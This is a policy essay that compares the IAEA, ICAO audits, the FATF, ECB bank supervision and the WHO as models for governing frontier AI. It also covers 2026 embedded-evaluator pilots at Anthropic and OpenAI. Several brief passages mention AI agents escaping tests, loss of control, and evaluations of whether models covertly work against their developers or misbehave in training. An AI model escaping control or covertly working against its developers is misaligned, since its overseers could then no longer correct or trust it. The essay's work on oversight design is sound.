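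This kind of accounting works poorly for AI models because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. The thief also needs only hardware to run the copy and can skip the weeks of conversion that plutonium requires. Belfield reports RAND's 2024 finding that no AI company yet had security likely to stop a cybercrime syndicate. An inspectorate would therefore have to act before release or during training, which takes months. Proposals to verify training remotely aim to use those months.

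Nabil thinks AI differs too much from nuclear energy for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. He argues that data, algorithms and AI expertise are much easier to obtain than the fissile material, reactors and often secret knowledge that nuclear energy needs. This objection, like Roberts and colleagues' doubt about material bottlenecks, is much weaker for frontier AI.

He also points out that private companies play a much larger part in AI. But they own many nuclear plants too, and IAEA inspectors enter those plants because governments have agreed to let them in. Private ownership matters more in AI because a model's weights and training methods may be the company's most valuable secrets. An inspector with full access to a frontier laboratory might learn far more that would help a competitor than one who counts fuel rods.

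Nabil's most important argument is that China, Russia and the United States all consider the spread of nuclear weapons harmful, while experts still dispute the long-term dangers of AI. The incidents of 2026 have probably narrowed that gap, at least for cyberattacks by AI agents. But even after Hiroshima, governments took 12 years to found the IAEA and 25 to bring the NPT into force.

The analogy is also weak because nuclear-armed states accept only limited inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers let the IAEA choose only among facilities they have offered for inspection, and it cannot demand access to their weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept checks only on specified items. These limits make some sense when the aim is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but loss of control of AI is most likely to begin in the countries that already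 lead in the technology. An AI agency on the IAEA's terms could thoroughly inspect countries with little AI development, but it could inspect American and Chinese laboratories only where their governments allowed it.

Even states under comprehensive safeguards can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption in AI could be far larger, because armies and offices can use the same model.

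The IAEA's inspection powers also mostly concern weapons, not accidents. It publishes safety standards for reactors and sends expert teams to review them, but the standards generally don't bind states, and the teams come when a state invites them. An AI agent that escapes from a test has more in common with a reactor accident than with a government secretly building a bomb. To prevent loss of control, an AI regulator would need compulsory powers over safety that governments have never given the IAEA.

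## Audits of national regulators in aviation and finance

An international body could audit national regulators rather than frontier laboratories, which would keep its inspectors away from the laboratories' secrets. The auditors would check that a state has adequate rules and enforces them, and the state would regulate its own companies. Aviation and finance have both worked roughly this way for decades, so the approach has a track record to judge.

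### A certificate for states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. To get a certificate, a state would have to write the organization's minimum standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. In one version of the proposal, the state would have to license:

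- the training and release of models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

The 10²⁴ figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and in 2026 it would cover many models well behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected the figure would need adjusting.

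This arrangement, known as jurisdictional certification, is enforced through trade. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling chips and models to those states. The penalties would come from national customs and export laws rather than from the organization itself, so the organization belongs on the audit rung of the ladder.

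The five-state example shows why governments might not carry out the threat. Suppose the lax state loses 1.5 units a year for each market that closes to it, and an importing state loses 0.5 units by closing its market. The lax state will adopt safeguards only if its losses from abstaining rise by at least 3.2 units, so three closed markets are enough (4.5 units) and two are not (3 units). Any one of the other four states can therefore save 0.5 units by continuing to trade and still enjoy the extra safety, provided the other three close their markets. If two states keep trading, only two markets close, and the lax state won't adopt safeguards.

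Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with the lax one would lose its own certificate and up to 4.5 units of trade with the other three. Enforcement would then become the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. The drawback is that if one key market left, the others would have to cut it off or drop the rule, which could set off a cascade.

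Under the proposal, national regulators would act as a "firewall", keeping companies' secrets from the international staff. The standards would still reveal some of them. To set a sensible compute threshold, for example, the organization needs to know how efficiently the best developers now train their models. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could sometimes adopt a standard on a state's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons. That might work among allies, but China seems unlikely to limit its laboratories on an unexplained recommendation from the United States.

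States too small to build a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

Ho and colleagues also use aviation and money-laundering bodies as models for setting AI standards, but three people worked on both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement. They doubt that standards could keep up with the technology, and ask what would make states join. Certification would give states a reason to join, provided that losing access to other members' markets would seriously harm them.

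### How ICAO audits a state

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It writes standards for everything from pilots' licences to runways, and since 1999 it has audited how well states apply them. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Its auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working safety regulator. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 states:

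| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that lets inspectors see aircraft, sites and records | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| State system | Authorities with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Technical personnel | Qualified, trained inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
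| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing | Checks before a pilot or airline may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | Inspections afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Getting known problems fixed in time | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The scores come from a long questionnaire, which had 790 questions in the edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024. A state's "effective implementation" is

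satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it passes. Every question counts equally, so a state that fails 70 of 700 scores 90% whether the failures concern outdated manuals or uninspected airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which matter most for operational safety.

The most serious result of an ICAO audit is a "significant safety concern", which means the state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. This is a judgement about the regulator, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that it does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in the companies. ICAO also helps states fix the problems it finds. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain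 and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved its significant safety concern.

### Who closes the airport

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, states must recognise one another's licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state's regulator falls short, other states have grounds to refuse its licences and certificates. China's aviation law, for instance, makes recognition of foreign certificates conditional on those standards.

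The United States runs its own assessments of foreign regulators. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that a country does not meet ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out or stop them from adding flights to the United States. It kept Mexico downgraded from 2021 to 2023, despite heavy traffic between the two countries. The EU publishes a list of banned airlines, which often includes every airline a state has certified. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 states with inadequate oversight.

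ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand's aviation regulator in 2015. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that year, and the FAA downgraded the country in December. ICAO cleared the concern in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025. A good audit therefore doesn't guarantee market access, because each importing state decides for itself.

This works partly because an aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials know which airline it belongs to and which state certified it. An AI model can answer a customer through a server in a third country, or help to design a product that shows no trace of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Import bans would probably work for the main products of well-known developers, but much less well for AI used deep in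 a supply chain.

### What the scores show

The global average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69% for 2025. States have found it much easier to write rules and train inspectors than to get problems fixed. The first five elements in the table, which cover laws, organisation and staff, rose by 9.6 points on average, while the last three, which cover how regulators use them, rose by only 3.7.

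African Pilot (2026) reports that Nigeria's oversight score rose from 70% to 91% after an ICAO validation mission in April 2026. Validation missions check whether a state has corrected earlier failings. They are far more likely to find improvements than new problems, so Nigeria's oversight may have improved less than its score did.

Results from full audits are more mixed. Of 89 score changes between consecutive audits, 50 were improvements averaging 20.8 points and 39 (44%) were declines averaging 15.3 points. ICAO treats the net gain of about five points as a sign that its audits help. They may, but the many declines mean that either oversight deteriorates quickly or different auditors and questions give quite different results for the same regulator.

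Audits are also slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities of all kinds in 2025 and seven postponements. At that pace, the average state would have one about every ten years. Auditors identified 2,862 problems that year, while ICAO closed 985. By the end of 2024, six states, including Yemen and Somalia, had never had an audit. ICAO is considering whether old results should expire.

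### Do the audits prevent accidents?

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Most of that period came before the audits, and jet engines, radar and better training would have made flying safer without them.

ICAO's own comparison applies the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 to later traffic, which projects far more accidents than actually occurred. This is a weak counterfactual because it assumes that nothing else would have improved after 1999. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety work also contributed, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

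A more direct test would be to check whether states with low scores have more accidents, but fatal accidents are now so rare that this is hard. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents on large scheduled aircraft worldwide, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a state with 100,000 departures a year would expect one in about 90 years. If bad oversight tripled the risk, the state would still have about a 72% chance of having none in a decade, compared with 90% for a state with average risk. An evaluator would have to pool data from many states over many years. Even then, fewer accidents in high-scoring states would not prove that oversight was the reason, because rich countries tend to have both newer aircraft and better-funded regulators.

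Following the same states over time would be more informative, since it would show whether accidents or near misses change after their scores do. Year-to-year global figures are little help. According to ICAO (2025), accidents rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, then fell to 85 in 2025. Deaths rose from 72 to 296 to 387 over the same years, and 260 of the 387 occurred in a single crash.

A regulator can also score well in an audit and still fail seriously. The United States has long scored well above the global average, yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries had largely relied on the American approval. After the second crash, China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Under jurisdictional certification, every importing state would similarly depend on the American regulator's view of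 American AI models. Importing states would need to keep the right to disagree with that regulator and some of the expertise to do so.

### Two ratings for every state

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and its mandate later expanded to include combating the financing of terrorism. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. More than 200 countries and territories have nevertheless committed to them, and experts from other states evaluate how well each country or territory performs.

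The evaluators give two sets of ratings. "Technical compliance" covers whether a state has the laws and powers in the 40 recommendations. "Effectiveness" covers 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict launderers and seize their money. A state could rate high on the first and low on the second if it had an excellent law requiring companies to disclose their true owners, but its police still couldn't find out who owns a shell company.

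The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that certification could work for AI. But the same report found that 52% of the states assessed had adequate laws on the true owners of companies, and only 9% were effective in that area. ICAO's table has a similar but smaller gap between law and practice.

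### What the grey list does

The FATF publishes two lists of states with serious weaknesses. The grey list contains those that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The black list contains the worst cases, which at the end of 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF asks other countries to take extra precautions or countermeasures against them.

Under the FATF's rules for the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a state came up for review if, for example, it fell short on at least 20 recommendations or got the lowest rating for at least six outcomes. It then usually had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it.

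Most of the pressure on grey-listed states comes from banks, which ask more questions, charge more or decide that a small market isn't worth the effort, though the FATF does not tell them to stop dealing with these states. EU law also requires extra checks on transactions with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which closely follows the FATF's.

Estimates of the damage from listing vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An earlier study of interbank payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad. It found no change in the number of payments they sent and limited evidence of an effect on trade. Robert Kudrle found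 no consistent effect on banking investment when international bodies blacklisted tax havens in 2000.

The three studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. A country may also be listed just when investors have other reasons to leave, which would make the effect of listing look larger than it is. Still, even a modest loss of foreign payments can hurt a poor country, and governments behave as though listing matters. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listed states were quicker to pass FATF-compliant laws against terrorist financing.

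After more than three decades, the FATF can show that states changed their laws, but not that money laundering has fallen. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody has a reliable count from before or after the rules took effect. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a critic of the FATF regime, estimated in 2020 that it deprived criminals of about 0.1% of their proceeds and cost businesses over a hundred times the amount recovered. The benefit could be larger than Pol's figure, which leaves out crimes that the rules deter.

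### Poorer states and charities

Most listed states are poor or middle-income, and many had little part in writing the rules. Evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on companies' true owners, and gave it the lowest rating for the related outcome. It stayed off the grey list because its other results kept it clear of the threshold. The FATF upgraded the United States on this point in 2024, after Congress passed a disclosure law. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

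The FATF applied its threshold as written, and it has listed rich countries too, including Iceland in 2019. But the threshold counts failings regardless of how much money passes through them. One failing in the American financial system may let through more dirty money than 20 in a country with three banks.

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will generally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and will give them up to two years to improve before listing them. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. This is a sensible correction, although it came 24 years after the first blacklist.

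Charities have also suffered. After the September 2001 attacks, the FATF described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Banks became wary of them, and a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with financial services. Some governments used the standard as a pretext. In 2020 Turkey passed a law, supposedly to meet FATF requirements, that gave its interior ministry more power to inspect associations and suspend their leaders.

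The FATF dropped the "particularly vulnerable" wording in 2016. In 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its rules, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation so that states should apply only focused, proportionate measures to organisations at real risk. When it grey-listed Turkey in 2021, it also urged the government not to disrupt legitimate charities. An AI standard could create similar opportunities for abuse, because a government that must control dangerous open-weight models could use that duty to close a university laboratory or a software project run by its critics.

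### What AI could borrow

The FATF's most useful idea for AI is its separate rating for outcomes. An AI auditor could measure outcomes better than the FATF can, because it could test every national AI regulator on detecting the same planted capabilities in AI models and compare the results. The FATF cannot run an equivalent test by sending known criminals through a country's banks and counting how many are caught.

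Accident investigation is the weakest area in ICAO's audits. States scored only 56% for it in 2024, mainly because many lack proper rules, money and investigators. About 45% of states also cannot be sure of attracting and keeping enough technical staff for their aviation or accident authorities, partly because industry pays better. The shortage would be worse for AI regulators, because AI companies pay far more than airlines. Some small states share aviation oversight through regional bodies, which ICAO has also begun to assess. Caribbean countries could do the same for AI incidents without waiting for a world agency.

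Aviation standards, however, draw on decades of accident investigations, while developers and governments still disagree about how to test a frontier model. An audit against immature standards would mostly show whether states had adopted them. ICAO is also slow to change its audit questions. It published new ones on airlines' safety management at the end of 2024 and began using them in August 2026, and developers released several generations of frontier models in those 20 months.

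Aviation and AI also differ in how many states matter. Aviation audits are useful almost everywhere because nearly every country has an airport and many have airlines. Frontier developers are in so few countries that the AI organization would achieve little without the United States and China. Auditing other countries would still help to prevent developers from moving to lax ones and to control large data centres.

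The threat of exclusion is also much weaker against those two. The FAA can turn away a foreign airline with little inconvenience to American travellers, who can fly with others. Suppose that in the five-state example the lax state makes the models that everyone else uses, and each of the others would lose 10 units by doing without them. Each would gain only 1.8 units from the lax state's safeguards, so none would willingly close its market. Smaller states might still pay for certification to keep their access to chips.

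The United States accepts audits of its regulators in other fields. ICAO examines the FAA, and the FATF evaluates American controls on money laundering. The United States has good reasons to take part in the aviation audits, since Americans fly on foreign airlines and American airlines need to land abroad. An AI certificate could give American developers a comparable benefit if it replaced separate tests in dozens of countries. That benefit would probably persuade Washington more than any appeal to global governance, but it depends on the EU and other large markets being willing to refuse uncertified models, including American ones.

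## The European Central Bank as bank supervisor

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks directly since November 2014, whereas aviation and money-laundering auditors check the national regulators that supervise companies. The ECB can send inspectors into a bank, order it to hold more capital or take away its licence, even if the bank's home government disagrees. Its twelve-year record shows what happens when governments give a supranational body such power over large private companies.

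### Why governments gave up the power

Before 2014 each government supervised its own banks, although the banks lent and competed across borders. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, argue that national supervisors ignore the damage their banks can do abroad. A central supervisor takes that damage into account and is less likely to be captured by local banks. *Governance and policy challenges* makes a similar argument using a model in which banks compete internationally under national rules. As in the five-state example, a strict state bears the full burden of its rules but shares the benefit with the others.

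During the debt crisis, Ireland spent about €64 billion rescuing its banks and in 2010 needed a rescue itself. Banks also held a lot of their own governments' debt, so a government's financial trouble weakened its banks, and failing banks then strained its finances further. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a common supervisor existed. They set this condition because Germany and other lender countries did not want to pay for failures at banks they had no power to supervise.

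Governments therefore gave up the power partly in exchange for money, but few of them received it in the form they expected. They capped direct aid to banks at €60 billion, attached strict conditions and have never used this aid. The ECB still took over within 29 months of the summit, because the EU treaties already allowed governments to give it supervisory tasks by unanimous vote. An AI agency would have no such treaty clause and no central bank to house it.

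### How the ECB selects and supervises banks

A bank normally comes under direct ECB supervision if it meets any of these conditions:

- its assets exceed €30 billion
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, and are at least €5 billion
- it is one of the three most important banks in its country
- it has large cross-border activities
- it has asked for or received direct aid from the common rescue fund

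The ECB directly supervises just over 110 banks, which hold more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 1,900 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them. It also decides on licences for banks of every size.

The size limit resembles the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public development bank, soon challenged it in court, arguing that it was too low-risk to need ECB supervision. EU judges rejected the argument, with the final ruling in 2019. To be exempt, a large bank must show that national supervision would serve the law's aims better, and low risk alone is not enough. The rule therefore covers some safe banks, but it gives banks little room to dispute ECB supervision.

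Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. The team's leader is an ECB official, usually from a different country than the bank. The team follows the bank's figures all year, while separate on-site missions check, for example, whether loans are as sound as the bank reports.

The team normally scores the bank once a year on its business model, its management, and the risks to its capital and its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). The overall score runs from 1 for the lowest risk to 4 for the highest, and it influences how much capital the ECB demands. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses. A bank with €100 billion of assets, after weighting them for risk, must ordinarily hold at least 8% of that amount, or €8 billion, as capital. If the ECB demanded an extra 2%, the bank would need €10 billion, plus the other buffers that banks must hold.

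The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its yearly turnover, or up to twice what the bank gained by breaking the rules. Most fines have been small. Its stronger tools are requiring extra capital, restricting dividends or lines of business, and removing managers. It can use these before anyone has proved an offence.

### Whether banks behave differently

Bad loans at the large banks fell from about 8% of lending in 2014 to about 2% a decade later. The ECB pressed banks to clean up their books, but economic recovery and very low interest rates also helped borrowers. Some governments also guaranteed packages of bad loans so that banks could sell them.

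Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) come closer to isolating the ECB's effect in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*. They combined credit registers, which record individual loans, from 15 European countries. They compared lending before and after the change of supervisor in 2014, and also used countries outside the euro area as a comparison.

Researchers found that supranational supervision reduced credit to firms with a high risk of default and increased it to firms with no overdue loans. The effect was strongest at banks operating in countries under financial stress. The ECB seems to have moved credit from weak firms to sound ones rather than reducing risk by making banks lend less to everyone.

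There are reasons for caution. Banks knew in advance that the ECB would supervise them, and in 2014 it examined the books of 130 of them before taking over, so some of the effect may come from that one-off clean-up. Franco Fiordelisi and colleagues reported in 2017 that banks expecting ECB supervision had cut lending more than other banks while the ECB prepared to take over. A 2024 version of the credit-register study, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, had five authors, three of whom worked at the ECB. The study's data are also proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

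American banks provide a cleaner comparison. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks do not choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same bank under the same rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered the years 1996 to 2010 and banks with assets below $10 billion, which were examined every 12 or 18 months.

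The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly undid the downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervisors. A change of examiner is unlikely to make a bank's loans worse, so the most likely explanation is that federal examiners made banks admit losses sooner.

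Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures and more problem banks in states with lenient supervisors. Stricter supervision is not always better, however, since it can also prevent sound lending. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation, because other differences between the states could explain part of the result. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks in 2012, as a letter to them from the state supervisors' association shows (CSBS, 2012), and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors they studied.

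An AI regulator could copy the rotation with few extra resources. If two evaluation teams took turns testing the same developer on a fixed schedule, the regulator would be able to tell from the results within a few years whether one team was lenient.

### A strict centre with less information

The ECB makes the supervisory decisions but depends on national staff for much of its information. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) model this as a principal-agent problem. In their model, the central supervisor is stricter than the local one and acts against banks that the local supervisor would have spared. This gives local supervisors less reason to look for problems, because what they find leads to decisions they do not want.

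The chance that a supervisor corrects a risky bank is the chance of finding the problem multiplied by the chance of acting on it. In this simplified model, which uses invented figures, the outcome depends on how much local effort falls.

| Who decides | Problem found | Supervisor acts if found | Risky banks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local supervisor | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Central supervisor, same local effort | 80% | 90% | 72% |
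| Central supervisor, less local effort | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Central supervisor, very little local effort | 40% | 90% | 36% |

Centralising helps here as long as local staff still find at least 44% of the problems. Below that share, the strict central supervisor does worse than the lenient local one it replaced, and banks may take more risk because they expect nobody to notice. The credit-register results suggest that the ECB has stayed above that threshold, at least for lending to companies.

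The ECB does, however, depend on national authorities for inspections. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors found that ECB staff led only 12% of on-site inspections and that national authorities supplied 92% of the inspectors. The ECB can send more of its own staff, but they may know less about local banks. An international AI inspectorate that relied on American staff to inspect American laboratories would have a worse version of the same problem if those staff thought its rules too strict.

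### Who can question the ECB

A Supervisory Board prepares the ECB's decisions on banks. It includes the national supervisors, who must act in the interest of the EU as a whole and can be outvoted. The board's draft decisions take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, objects.

The board's chair answers questions in public at the European Parliament at least twice a year, and can discuss confidential matters privately with a few of its senior members. Parliament must approve the chair's appointment, but it can't remove a chair for supervising badly, because the law allows removal only for serious misconduct or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job.

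A bank that objects to an ECB decision has a month to ask for an internal review. Five outside experts then give an opinion, normally within two months, on whether the ECB followed its procedures and the law. The ECB has to reconsider, but it can keep the original decision.

The courts have more power. In 2020 they annulled fines of up to €4.3 million on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries because the ECB had not properly explained how it set the amounts. In a 2023 case involving Crédit Lyonnais, however, the Court of Justice ruled that a lower court had gone too far by replacing the ECB's assessment of risk with its own. Judges can make the ECB give good reasons, but they largely leave the technical judgement to the supervisor. Courts would probably treat an AI regulator's assessment of how dangerous a model is in much the same way.

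Only banks and others directly affected can bring most of these challenges, and they complain when the ECB is too strict. A saver who thinks it is too lenient has no comparable route. Checking whether the ECB is too lenient falls largely to the Court of Auditors. The treaties let the Court examine the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management, but the ECB took this to exclude its decisions on individual banks and withheld documents. The Court reported in 2016 that without these documents it could not assess important parts of the ECB's supervision, and it met similar limits in an audit published in 2018. The two institutions agreed on access to confidential files in 2019.

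In its 2023 report on credit risk, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the ECB's capital requirements did not give assurance that banks had covered their risks. It also found that the ECB did not escalate its measures enough when a bank's credit risk stayed high and its controls remained weak. The auditors could hardly have reached these conclusions from published figures.

### What the public cannot see

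The ECB publishes most banks' extra capital requirements and the overall distribution of scores. It withholds individual banks' scores, mainly because a bad score could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Secrecy also encourages banks to be frank with their supervisor.

Because the scores are confidential, outsiders can't check whether low scores come before failures. If the ECB gave a bank a good score a year before it collapsed, the public might never learn of it. Both major studies of central supervision relied on data that few outside researchers could obtain. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing scores after, say, five years, when they can no longer cause a run. Information about AI models goes out of date faster than information about banks, so an AI regulator could publish sooner, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

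### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The American companies have proposed a voluntary form of close supervision. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House accord, agreeing to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

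Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture six days after Amodei's promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's" that lets evaluators watch models in training, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

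Accenture's independence is doubtful. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to other firms, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it (Anthropic 2025). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. On the day the evaluation was announced, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

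Banks pay for their supervision too, a total of more than €600 million a year. But the fee is compulsory, the ECB sets it by a formula, and a bank that dislikes its score can't switch to a more lenient supervisor. Company funding is therefore less of a problem than letting companies choose whom they fund. METR, a non-profit that Anthropic was also talking to, says it takes no money from AI companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

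OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are much narrower than a bank supervisor's:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run, less than METR had proposed |
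| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says it gives the assessors some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is probably more access than most outside testers have had, but less than employees have. Nobody outside can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

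In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) A bank cannot veto its ECB inspectors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

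Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, an approved list does not protect employees who want to report something their managers would rather keep quiet.

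The evaluators have negotiated better terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the firm's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. The Court of Auditors used the same right against the ECB in 2016 and got better access three years later. However, the Court's role was backed by a treaty and the ECB could not drop it, whereas OpenAI can decline to renew a pilot.

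Neither company has announced that evaluators may stop a release or a training run. Evaluators can influence these decisions only by warning managers or the public. If the ECB could only publish reports, it would presumably have had much less effect on how banks lend. But giving Accenture or Apollo a veto now would be hard to justify, because a private firm that can block a competitor's or client's product needs to be subject to court review, appeals and conflict-of-interest rules, as the ECB is. The science is also immature. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

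By early December, Anthropic had named one evaluator with close business ties to it, and OpenAI had begun four limited pilots. Apollo plans to publish two reports from its four months of work, which would run until about March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would take about eight weeks and cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

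## The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, depends heavily on what governments choose to tell it about outbreaks. It has to ask them for information, whereas the European Central Bank can demand a bank's records and send in inspectors. The WHO's experience offers evidence on whether states report dangerous events promptly and whether readiness scores predict how countries cope with a real emergency. Proposals for regulating AI raise both questions.

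### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, two years after China was slow to disclose an outbreak of SARS, a dangerous lung disease. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event after they learn of it. If it could become an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

Smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of influenza always qualify. For anything else, officials ask four questions, and two yes answers mean they must notify WHO:

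- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Neither deadline starts to run if a hospital or city government doesn't pass the information up. National procedures add further steps. In Britain, the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the health ministry to sign off before any information goes to WHO.

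WHO also gathers unofficial reports, including news stories. Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a state must reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about one of these reports. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. WHO cannot send investigators without the state's consent.

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts and from the affected state, neither of which can veto the decision. In 2022 the current director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one over mpox although most of the committee was against it. This is the closest WHO comes to supranational power, but a declaration leads only to advice. States can ignore the recommendations or impose stricter travel and trade measures, provided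 they give WHO their reasons. The regulations contain no fines or other sanctions.

### The first ten weeks of COVID-19

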